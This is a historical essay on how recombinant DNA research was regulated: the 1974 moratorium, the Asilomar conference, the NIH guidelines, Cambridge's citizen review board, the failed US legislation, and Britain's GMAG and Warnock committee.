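They did not ask anyone to stop work. The moratorium came a year later, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* dates it from this meeting. The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee, and in April 1974 he and six colleagues met for a day at MIT. Berg remembered Norton Zinder saying that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments.

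The result, known as the Berg letter, appeared in July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- making plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, or new combinations of resistance that did not exist in nature;
- linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

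They asked scientists only to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to a plasmid. They also asked the NIH director to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The moratorium was narrow and due for review within months. The eleven signers of the letter included Berg, Boyer, Cohen and others well placed to do the experiments, so they were giving up their own opportunities. They also had the Academy's endorsement. Szilard had neither advantage in 1939 when he tried to persuade physicists in Paris to delay papers on fission.

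The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Full compliance is still plausible, because the field was small and scientists would have gained little from results they could not publish.

Scientists reacted differently to the call for a moratorium. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, was furious, partly because the version in *Nature* had dropped a word and so seemed to ban his long-standing research. Anyone drafting a moratorium should probably show the text to the people whose work it would stop before publishing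 it.

NIH established its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) on 7 October 1974, less than three months after the letter appeared.

### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 molecular biologists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, returned to Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Berg had chosen the participants. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. On the opening morning, David Baltimore of MIT told the participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

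Three working groups had drafted proposals. The plasmid group's long document sorted experiments into classes and prescribed precautions for each. Anderson asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had little. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer demanded to know what had changed in the six months since Watson signed the letter. The virus group had not realised its report was due and wrote it the night before the conference opened. It recommended that most experiments follow existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented because he wanted experiments with animal-virus DNA to wait for safer vectors.

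The discussion had mostly concerned physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, until Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, led a session on biological containment. This meant using hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that bacteria would die if a careless worker let them escape. The idea gave people who wanted to resume work a practical way to do so, and some of the virus specialists stayed up that night designing a safer vector.

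On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and one lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night writing a statement.

The next morning Brenner forced a vote on the proposition "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." It passed overwhelmingly. The participants then argued about details until lunch, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and Cohen, who protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording.

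*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) shows that the conference replaced the moratorium. It reports agreement that most of the work should proceed behind barriers matched to its estimated risk, graded as minimal, low, moderate or high. A few experiments remained off limits, namely those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, with toxin genes, or with more than 10 litres of culture if the product might be harmful. These exceptions may explain why the National Library of Medicine describes the conference as endorsing the moratorium.

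The RAC met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, so rules applied as soon as the pause ended. The committee was already in place because the organisers had asked for it seven months earlier.

### Writing the guidelines

The RAC took most of 1975 to turn the Asilomar principles into rules that laboratories could follow. A subcommittee under David Hogness of Stanford wrote a draft, which the full committee revised in July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Many scientists wrote in to criticise the revised draft, most of them because they found it too lax. A new subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter then wrote another version. In December the RAC met in La Jolla, California, with the three texts printed line by line for comparison, and voted on them item by item.

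The committee's chairman, DeWitt Stetten, then telephoned Fredrickson, NIH's director since that July, to tell him that the country had its rules. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that Stetten came back with drooping shoulders and told the others, "He wants to have a public hearing on them". (The National Library of Medicine names Fredrickson as the committee's first chairman, but his own account and the committee's 1976 roster both name Stetten.) The hearing took place in February 1976, and Fredrickson issued the guidelines on 23 June.

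### How the 1976 rules worked

A scientist planning an experiment first checked whether the guidelines prohibited it. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six prohibitions, twice as many as at Asilomar:

- using DNA from dangerous pathogens or from moderately risky tumour viruses;
- deliberately transferring genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin;
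- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species;
- releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA into the environment;
- giving microbes drug resistance that they are not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a medicine less useful;
- growing more than 10 litres of a recombinant organism known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC granted an exception.

If the experiment was allowed, the scientist looked up its physical and biological containment levels. The biological levels in the table apply to *E. coli* K-12, a strain that biologists had grown in laboratories since the 1920s and used in most of this research.

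| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Also safety cabinets for procedures likely to put organisms into the air |
| P3 | Also lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airtight cabinets, in which scientists work through gloves fixed to the cabinet |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12 with ordinary laboratory vectors |
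| EK2 | A weakened host or vector; in laboratory tests, no more than one in 100 million may survive outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates |

Even P2 changed how some laboratories worked. Fredrickson describes how, before the controversy, molecular biologists sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, protected by a plug of cotton.

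The levels depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. Experiments with monkey or human DNA were the most restricted, because the DNA might carry hidden viruses able to infect people. They required P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so these experiments were possible only in the country's few P4 laboratories. Experiments with DNA from harmless bacteria that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* needed only P1 and EK1.

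The rules let scientists use less containment once they knew more about the DNA they were handling, which gave them a reason to find out. Suppose a biologist wanted to study a single chicken gene. She would usually do a "shotgun" experiment, cutting up all the chicken's DNA, putting the fragments into bacteria and searching for the colony with the right one. Because she did not know what else she was transferring, the rules required P3 and EK2. If she first purified the gene to at least 99% of the DNA by weight and showed that no harmful genes were present, she could lower one of the two levels by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had isolated a harmless colony from the shotgun experiment and characterised it thoroughly, she could continue at P2 and EK1.

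She also had to estimate the hazard and describe the containment in her grant application. Her university had to set up a biohazard committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, to certify that the laboratory met the standard. NIH's scientific reviewers then checked her estimate of the hazard when they assessed the application. She had to train her staff, prepare for accidents and report any that happened.

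### Why NIH could act quickly, and why it then got stuck

NIH had leverage because it paid for much of the research, and the other federal agencies that funded such work soon adopted the same guidelines. Scientists also accepted its judgement because panels of their peers at NIH had been assessing their proposals for decades.

Fredrickson also made dealing with the risk a priority. He had barely heard of restriction enzymes when he took the job, but he later estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half his time from 1976 to 1978.

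Federal agencies must normally study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Such a study could have taken years, and Fredrickson issued the guidelines without waiting for one. He believed that scientists were becoming less willing to follow the Asilomar agreement and that cities would impose their own rules if NIH delayed. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued over this decision in May 1977, seeking to stop all recombinant DNA research.

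NIH could not easily revise its guidelines until 1979, although people often cite ease of revision as an advantage of guidelines. The 1976 document promised frequent revision but included no procedure for it. Fredrickson admits that within six months the rules clearly needed changing, but they then stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had to approve every change to a project in advance, which irritated researchers. Critics challenged any proposed relaxation on procedural grounds, and the staff of Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, went over the new draft in detail.

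The revised guidelines, in force from 2 January 1979, set out a procedure for changing them. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and the director decided. According to Talbot, NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. A two-paragraph procedure in 1976 might have prevented much of the delay, although Fredrickson had feared that too much formality would make the rules harder to change.

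### Chargaff's objection

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff argued that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it would be regulating research it also funded. He also thought that regulation by NIH would encroach on scientific freedom.

The early RAC's membership gave some grounds for his complaint about conflict of interest. All its original members were scientists, and several worked in the field. Hogness, who led the first drafting group, had signed the Berg letter, which cited his own unpublished experiments with fruit-fly DNA. The committee also lacked expertise in infectious disease. Fredrickson later wrote that it should have consulted specialists, who knew how unlikely *E. coli* K-12 was to start an epidemic.

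Fredrickson responded by letting outsiders watch. The RAC met in public, and NIH published the letters, transcripts and drafts in volumes that some 600 public libraries held. The RAC gained two lay members in 1976, a professor of government and a bioethicist. At the end of 1978 it expanded to 25 voting members, and the power to appoint them passed from the director of NIH to Califano. At least six of the 25 had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Local committees had to include at least two people from outside the institution. Fredrickson had doubts about the lay members, but came to think they eased the political tension.

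These measures made favouritism easier to see, but they did not remove NIH's interest in having the research go ahead. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, wrote in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the arrangement had worked "reasonably well". He credited this partly to federal funding, which made scientists reluctant to break the rules, and partly to the committee's openness and independence. But he also saw good arguments for separating oversight from funding in future. As a former member he was not a neutral judge of the committee, so his openness to separation carries more weight than his praise.

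### The insulin-gene breach

In early 1977 a group at UCSF led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman was racing other laboratories to clone the rat insulin gene. The work required P3 and EK2 containment, and NIH had to certify each EK2 combination of host and vector. Singer reports that by January NIH had certified the weakened strain χ1776 with only two plasmids, pSC101 and pCR1. The UCSF scientists used a newer one, pBR322, which the RAC had recommended but NIH had not yet certified. They said they had believed it was approved. When they learned it was not, they destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified plasmid and published the second result.

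NIH certified pBR322 that summer, so the breach probably endangered nobody. The scientists threw away a successful experiment in the middle of a race, which is good evidence that the guidelines affected their behavior. But NIH's monitoring had not exposed the breach. The public learned of it in September from Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, and in November senators questioned the people involved.

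NIH had the authority to withhold money and enough expertise to judge an experiment, but its information was weak because it depended on researchers and their universities to report on themselves. It did use this authority when it had a clear case. In 1980 it found that Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his ability to win new ones for three years.

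The leverage did not extend to companies that funded their own research, and bills in Congress to cover them failed. Most firms complied with the guidelines voluntarily (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

### The evidence for relaxing the rules

In June 1977 NIH held a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what scientists knew about *E. coli* K-12. The experts agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. It does not usually settle in a healthy bowel. It can pass through alive, so it might still transfer a plasmid to the bacteria that live there, but the plasmids the guidelines allowed could not move between cells on their own. A second plasmid had to enter the cell first and carry them across, which happened very rarely in tests.

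Some of this evidence was already available in 1975, when Anderson and a colleague told the Asilomar conference that K-12 posed little risk of passing plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for people to absorb such points. A conference with more infection specialists might have set lower containment levels from the start.

To test the feared hazard directly, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at NIH put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The experiment was slow to start because the guidelines required the strictest containment for viral DNA and opponents sued to prevent it. A court ruled for NIH in March 1978. The results, published in 1979, were largely reassuring. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some preparations that carried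 two copies of the viral DNA in a row did cause infection, but far less readily than the virus itself. Critics and supporters of the research each cited parts of the results.

NIH issued its first plan for a general programme of risk-assessment experiments in April 1979, three months after the relaxed guidelines came into force. The first relaxation therefore rested mainly on a review of what experts already knew about one strain, and the programme could only support later relaxations. The review was probably sound, and that strain was used in about 80% of studies, but the review did not show that the same experiments would be safe in other hosts.

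In 1976 the biologist with the chicken gene needed a P3 laboratory, a weakened strain and approval from NIH for her shotgun experiment. From January 1979 the revised rules required considerably less containment for work in *E. coli* K-12 and exempted some of the least worrying experiments. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment again for many K-12 experiments and let many scientists notify their local committee instead of sending NIH the details. In July 1981 NIH exempted work with K-12 from the guidelines, so she could do the experiment under ordinary good laboratory practice. The prohibited experiments did not become routine in the same way.

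### Was the danger ever real?

Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant colonies without any demonstrated hazard. Several of the people who had raised the alarm had lost patience with the restrictions well before then. Watson had turned against them by the time of Asilomar, and by early 1979 Singer was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. In 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary. The RAC refused, and in February 1982 voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

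The safety record is strong evidence about the experiments that people did, but much weaker evidence about those that the rules prohibited, such as giving bacteria the gene for botulinum toxin. Cloning frog genes was harmless, but that does not show that transferring a toxin gene would be. People in the early controversy grouped both kinds of experiment together as recombinant DNA. With hindsight, the technique was not especially dangerous, and the risk depended on which genes a scientist transferred and into which organism.

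Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC delayed the research by two or three years at most. He considers that delay reasonable given what people knew in 1975, and adds that scientists who raise doubts early are easier to trust later. Fredrickson agreed that the initial caution was reasonable but thought that what followed was an overreaction. He also pointed out that the Asilomar restrictions had made it harder to measure the danger, because the experiments that could settle the question were among the most tightly controlled. A pause meant to allow time for research on a hazard should probably exempt that research, or give it priority in the safest laboratories.

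In a 2015 report on Asilomar, Katja Grace concluded that the scientists were responding mostly to immediate risks from experiments that they or their colleagues were about to do. The episode is therefore a better example of stopping to check a present danger than of preparing for one decades away.

### What Asilomar left out

The organisers limited the 1975 conference to laboratory safety. Baltimore told participants at the start that the ethics of altering human genes and the possible military uses of the technique were outside its scope. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Berg had brought the social and ethical side of genetic engineering into an earlier, smaller meeting in January 1973. In 1975 Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, and asking for the moratorium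 to continue until the public had a say. Participants received the letter but did not formally discuss it.

Narrowing the agenda probably made agreement possible, since the participants barely managed to settle the safety questions in three and a half days. It also meant that no comparable body took up the questions left out. In June 1982, the RAC considered whether to prohibit the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided that the 1972 international convention already covered the matter, but the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention, was secretly violating it.

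Some of the scientists and institutions behind recombinant DNA also had commercial interests in it. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The Asilomar statement warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but it proposed nothing specific beyond the 10-litre limit. By 1980 the RAC was reviewing production plans that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily, and it had to decide whether to close its meetings to protect their trade secrets.

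Scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, joined by more ethicists, social scientists and security specialists than in 1975. The organisers considered the 1975 agenda too narrow, so they made pathogen research and biological weapons one of the main themes and devoted another to organisms intended for release, which laboratory containment cannot make safe.

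## Choosing between guidelines and law, and deciding who takes part

The NIH guidelines of 1976 bound scientists who took federal money, but companies using only their own money could ignore them. Guidelines bind people through funding or professional duty, whereas a statute binds everyone and carries legal penalties. Officials also have to decide who will write and apply the rules. At NIH in 1976, almost all of those people were scientists. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the US Congress and the British government all considered other arrangements, some of which worked much better than others.

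### The Cambridge citizens' board

In February 1976 Harvard University advertised a public meeting in the classified section of a Cambridge newspaper. The notice said the meeting was about renovating a laboratory for work on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". It did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Harvard biologists who thought the P3 laboratory unsafe then invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal debate. In June a local weekly put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to make a car park, called a hearing.

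The Cambridge City Council held its hearing on recombinant DNA research on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations. He also warned the press and public about Frankenstein. But he asked why anyone should do this research in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, a question the Asilomar conference had passed over. That made the research a matter of local public health, and Massachusetts cities already had broad powers to stop anything that might harm public health.

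On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that it covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 containment. Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work, but the report from the time is more likely to be right, because the council's review board was also asked only about P3. With extensions, the pause lasted until February 1977.

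When the City of Cambridge (1976) announced the board's members in August, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had rejected two other designs. If he had appointed supporters, opponents and a few neutral members, he said, the two sides would have spent their time trying to win over the neutrals. A board of scientists would have been no better, because scientists were the people in dispute and most already had a settled view. He chose residents instead, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases.

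The board could hire consultants, ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and take evidence from anyone. It could only advise the city's health commissioner, but the universities had good reason to cooperate because the council might ban the research if the board failed to agree on rules. The members met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing scientists from both sides (Cambridge Day, 2026). They wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research would be safe for the city.

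The lay board's members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under stricter conditions. They reported that fear of losing grants or researchers had never been an issue for them. This is an advantage of a lay board, although a city that depended on its universities might reasonably have wanted someone to weigh those losses.

The council adopted the recommendations 9–0 on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies. It also:

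- required a weakened host or vector (EK2) for every P3 experiment, and banned anything that NIH rated as more hazardous;
- made institutions test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether experimental bacteria were surviving in workers' guts;
- required each institution's biohazard committee to include technicians and an outsider approved by the city's health board;
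- created a city committee to review every proposal and visit laboratories;
- set a fine of $200 a day and allowed the health commissioner to close a facility.

A biologist in Cambridge could still search for a chicken gene at P3 and EK2, but could not do the same experiment with human DNA, because NIH required either P4 or EK3 for that. If NIH later lowered the containment for an experiment, the city committee had to approve the lower level.

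The ordinance changed what scientists did. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that experiments "legal by NIH" standards were forbidden in Cambridge. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, fearing delay, took gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory.

Two years later the system had nearly disappeared. In the spring of 1979 the chair of the city committee reported that the committee had lost too many members to be properly constituted. An ordinance passed in 1978 had also accidentally repealed the rules, and apparently nobody noticed until a company wrote to ask about them in 1980.

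### Why Congress passed nothing

*Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes Senator Edward Kennedy's view that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private". In late 1975 he sponsored a bill for a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, but the bill failed in the Senate. A federal committee then looked for an existing law that would extend the NIH guidelines to everybody, and found none that clearly fitted.

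The nearest was section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the government make rules to stop the spread of communicable disease. Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, explained that it would work legally but that many people thought it a bad precedent, because officials might go on to regulate other activities in the same way. (Burke Zimmerman worked on the legislation for a House subcommittee.)

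In April 1977 Kennedy and Representative Paul Rogers introduced the administration's bill in the Senate and House. It was one of "a dozen or so" bills, according to Russell (1984) in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, though other counts reach sixteen. The table shows what became of the Senate and House versions, and the compromise that followed. Its details of the Senate bill come from Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* and Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

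| Bill | Regulator | Powers and penalties | Stricter local rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1977 | National commission of 11, six of them non-biologists | Licences, inspectors, fines of up to $10,000 a day | No strong federal override |
| Rogers, 1977 | Department of Health, Education and Welfare | Fines of $5,000 a day, which an amendment raised to $50,000 | Restricted at first, then made easier |
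| Staggers and Rogers, 1978 | The same department, for two years | Inspection, a $5,000 fine, injunctions, suspension of grants | Only if necessary to protect health or the environment |

Many scientists at first supported the administration's bill, or at least accepted it, but they turned against it as the penalties rose and the limits on local rules weakened. The American Society for Microbiology and a Harvard-based group called Friends of DNA lobbied hard.

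New evidence that the risk was low helped them. Soon after the Falmouth workshop of June 1977, its chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote a letter reporting the experts' reassuring conclusions about *E. coli* K-12. The letter impressed Congress, although some workshop participants protested that he had overstated their agreement. Roy Curtiss, an early advocate of tighter restrictions, announced that he had changed his mind. Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill.

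Universities in particular wanted a federal law that would override local ones. When an amendment weakened the override in Rogers's bill, Harvard withdrew its support, and Harley Staggers, a House committee chairman, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. In the Crimson's *Playing to Win*, a congressional aide called Harvard's lobbying "extraordinarily aggressive". Environmental groups wanted local laws to stand because local councils gave the public a way to take part.

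Zimmerman said that nobody had ever proposed safety standards other than NIH's. In his view, scientists had misunderstood administrative law, and Congress had overloaded the bills with procedural amendments. The biologist Norton Zinder thought that scientists would have accepted a law that simply codified the guidelines, but that Congress had offered them large bureaucracies and harsh penalties. Both had a point. Fines of $50,000 a day were excessive for a hazard nobody had demonstrated, but a law could not simply codify the guidelines. NIH enforced them through grant applications, so a law covering companies needed its own inspectors and penalties.

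Zimmerman's answer was the short two-year bill that Staggers and Rogers sponsored. Fredrickson called it the most promising solution yet, but environmental groups opposed it because they hoped for a stronger one in the next session. The bill died for lack of interest, and by 1979 Congress had given up on passing a law.

The bill that most people could have accepted probably came a year too late. In the spring of 1977 Congress had recognised the problem and had enough political will to act, but the proposals before it were long and still changing. By the time a short bill was ready, the evidence of low risk had removed most of the urgency. Without a federal law, which even industry had endorsed, companies' compliance remained voluntary.

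### Did public participation build an industry?

Cambridge now has one of the world's densest concentrations of biotechnology companies, and Cambridge Day reports that 130 of them hold city permits. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in Issues in Science and Technology that public participation "proved essential for building trust" there. If they are right, officials could promise companies that letting citizens help write the rules would be good for business. The best evidence is Scheffler's account of how two early firms chose their sites.

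Biogen, founded in Geneva in 1978, began looking for an American laboratory in 1980. One investor warned it against Cambridge because of the city's biohazard committee. But its scientific advisers insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard, and its finance director pointed out that in Cambridge the battle "has been fought", whereas neighbouring towns were unpredictable.

Biogen then helped the city revive and rewrite its lapsed ordinance. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council brought back the citizens' board, which had been dormant since 1977. Biogen agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but refused a full permit review every year because it might lose its permission after spending millions of dollars on the building. The city settled for an annual inspection. The council passed the new ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci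 voting against it. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reported that firms would have to share the cost of enforcement.

The Genetics Institute, founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, tried to avoid Cambridge. It chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, and Ptashne offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan in early 1981. The city refused a permit and considered a complete ban. The company then tried Boston, where residents who were already fighting a power plant also organised against the company. It opened a laboratory there but could not expand into manufacturing, and in 1982 it settled in Cambridge.

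Somerville's residents took part as energetically as Cambridge's had, and they drove the company away, so participation alone did not attract business. Cambridge offered a settled procedure because it had already argued over university research before any company needed a decision. The citizens' board may well have helped to settle that procedure, since residents had less reason to reopen rules that their neighbours had written. Scheffler also found that by May 1982 no citizens came to oppose Biogen's plans for a larger plant.

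Other causes probably mattered more. The companies wanted to be in the area because of the universities. Cambridge had empty land beside Biogen's site, and a state limit on property taxes had made councils eager for commercial development. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company to come. In California, Genentech and others grew quickly in towns that scrutinized them less. The evidence supports only the more modest claim that strict local rules need not deter an industry if they are predictable and the location is good.

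Companies came to value such rules for financial reasons. Banks lending for expensive laboratories wanted assurance that neighbours would not stop the work, so they asked the Cambridge committee for proof of approval. The state's biotechnology trade association promoted ordinances modelled on Cambridge's. By 2024, about ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA.

### Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group

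British officials had a recent accident in mind when they considered recombinant DNA. In March 1973 a laboratory technician in London caught smallpox after watching an experiment with the virus. In hospital she infected two people visiting the patient next to her, and both died. A government committee was already studying dangerous pathogens when the Berg letter appeared in *Nature* in July 1974. Within a week the government announced a working party under Lord Ashby, and the Medical Research Council privately told its laboratories to stop the experiments the letter had warned about.

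Ashby's group took five months and recommended that the moratorium be "no more than a pause". Russell considers its report hasty, partly because the witnesses were mostly scientists who hoped to use the technique. A second group, under Sir Robert Williams, also consulted trade unions and employers. It proposed a code of practice and a central committee to apply it.

This committee, the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), began work at the end of 1976. It had nineteen members: a chairman, eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists representing laboratory workers, four representatives of the public and two of management. Scientists who did this research were a minority. One union, the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, had lobbied for the union seats because it wanted to prevent accidents rather than sue after them.

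American scientists could look up their experiments in the NIH guidelines, while British scientists sent proposals to GMAG. It considered the experiment, the laboratory and the experience of the staff, then assigned the work to one of four containment categories. By February 1978 it had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, including companies, and had placed four in the highest category. GMAG could change its judgements as evidence accumulated, without amending a long document.

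Submitting genetic manipulation experiments to Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) was voluntary until 1 August 1978. Ministers could make it compulsory without a new statute, by issuing regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, but defining the work to be covered caused a delay. The first draft covered any activity "likely to alter" the genetic constitution of any organism, which critics pointed out included making yoghurt and having children. GMAG helped to write a narrower definition.

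From then on, everyone who planned such work had to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety inspectorate. The regulations did not require laboratories to take GMAG's advice, but the HSE could prosecute them, and a court would probably ask why they had ignored the advice. The table applies the four tests to the British and American systems, drawing mainly on Russell's comparison.

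| Test | United States: NIH | Britain: GMAG and HSE, from August 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could withhold grants; companies complied voluntarily | Notification compulsory for everyone; HSE could prosecute |
| Capacity | Expert committee and staff; local committees did much of the work | Part-time committee; three specialist inspectors, with wider HSE support |
| Information | Relied on reports from researchers and universities | Saw every notified proposal; inspected before work in the two highest categories; could visit unannounced |
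| Consequence | Grant holders changed their experiments to comply | GMAG set containment case by case, for companies as well as universities |

Russell judges the British system much tighter than the American one. Its greatest advantage was in controlling companies, since NIH also changed what its own grant holders did. But a British scientist cleared for a low-risk category could move on to riskier work without telling anyone, and the HSE had no regular programme of follow-up visits. Central review suited a small country with few laboratories. American officials thought it would be too cumbersome for the United States, and they were probably right.

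The British system was less open. NIH's advisory committee met in public, while GMAG's members signed the Official Secrets Act. Companies feared that even this would not protect their patents or trade secrets. The union members refused any secrecy that might stop them from warning the people they represented. Under a compromise, a company could ask the chairman to treat details as sensitive, and members with conflicting interests would then leave the discussion. A parliamentary committee complained that this created "first and second class members". Russell defends the arrangement as a concession needed to cover industry at all.

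### What the outsiders added

Britain, by comparison, had meanwhile set up a Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group consisting only of experts. In February 1976 its inspector visited Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University and found no airlock, shower or changing facilities. He let this pass because he knew Bedson as an experienced and careful virologist. In August 1978 a photographer who worked at the university caught smallpox. She later died, and Bedson killed himself.

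The union that had lobbied for seats on GMAG published its copy of the confidential inquiry's report, which is how the public learned the findings. The pathogens group then admitted trade-union members. A trade unionist might not have noticed the missing airlock, but would have had less reason to let Bedson's reputation excuse it.

GMAG's appointments show how officials can weaken outside members without abolishing their seats. The education department picked the public's representatives without publishing criteria. After two years it asked one of them, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, to step down for the sake of "balance and continuity". Ravetz had been one of the more critical members and wanted to stay, while two of his colleagues were keen to leave.

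GMAG made technical improvements even with its broad membership. In November 1978 it published a new way of setting containment levels, which originated with Sydney Brenner, the biologist who had promoted biological containment at Asilomar. Brenner proposed estimating three probabilities: that an organism would reach a person and survive (access), that the foreign gene would work there (expression), and that its product would do harm (damage). Multiplying them gave a rough measure of the risk.

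Suppose a weakened bacterium has a one-in-a-million chance of access. If it carries a frog gene with a one-in-a-thousand chance of expression and a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage, the combined chance is one in a trillion. If it carries a toxin gene designed to work in bacteria, expression and damage may both be close to certain, and the combined chance rises to about one in a million. These numbers are invented, and many of the real ones were guesses, but a scientist who objected to a containment level now had to say which estimate was wrong. GMAG invited comments on the scheme and later adopted it.

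### Embryo research: six years to a statute

The next British dispute was over research on human embryos. The main objection was moral, so multiplying probabilities could not settle it. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. IVF often produced more embryos than doctors could use, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Most of its sixteen members were not scientists.

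The Warnock report of July 1984 recommended a statutory licensing authority. Under its proposals, scientists could study an embryo for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and going beyond that would be a crime. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's future axis, appears at about 15 days, and until about then an embryo can still split into twins. Warnock favoured a fixed number of days because anyone could check it, whereas people would never agree on when an embryo became a person. Three committee members dissented, opposing all such research.

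If Parliament had legislated on embryo research immediately, it would probably have banned it. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238–66 in favour of a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped the research. The bill failed only because opponents used up the time available for it. Ministers did not want to impose a decision on a question of conscience, so they consulted the public and in 1987 published a plan with two alternative clauses, one permitting research and the other prohibiting it.

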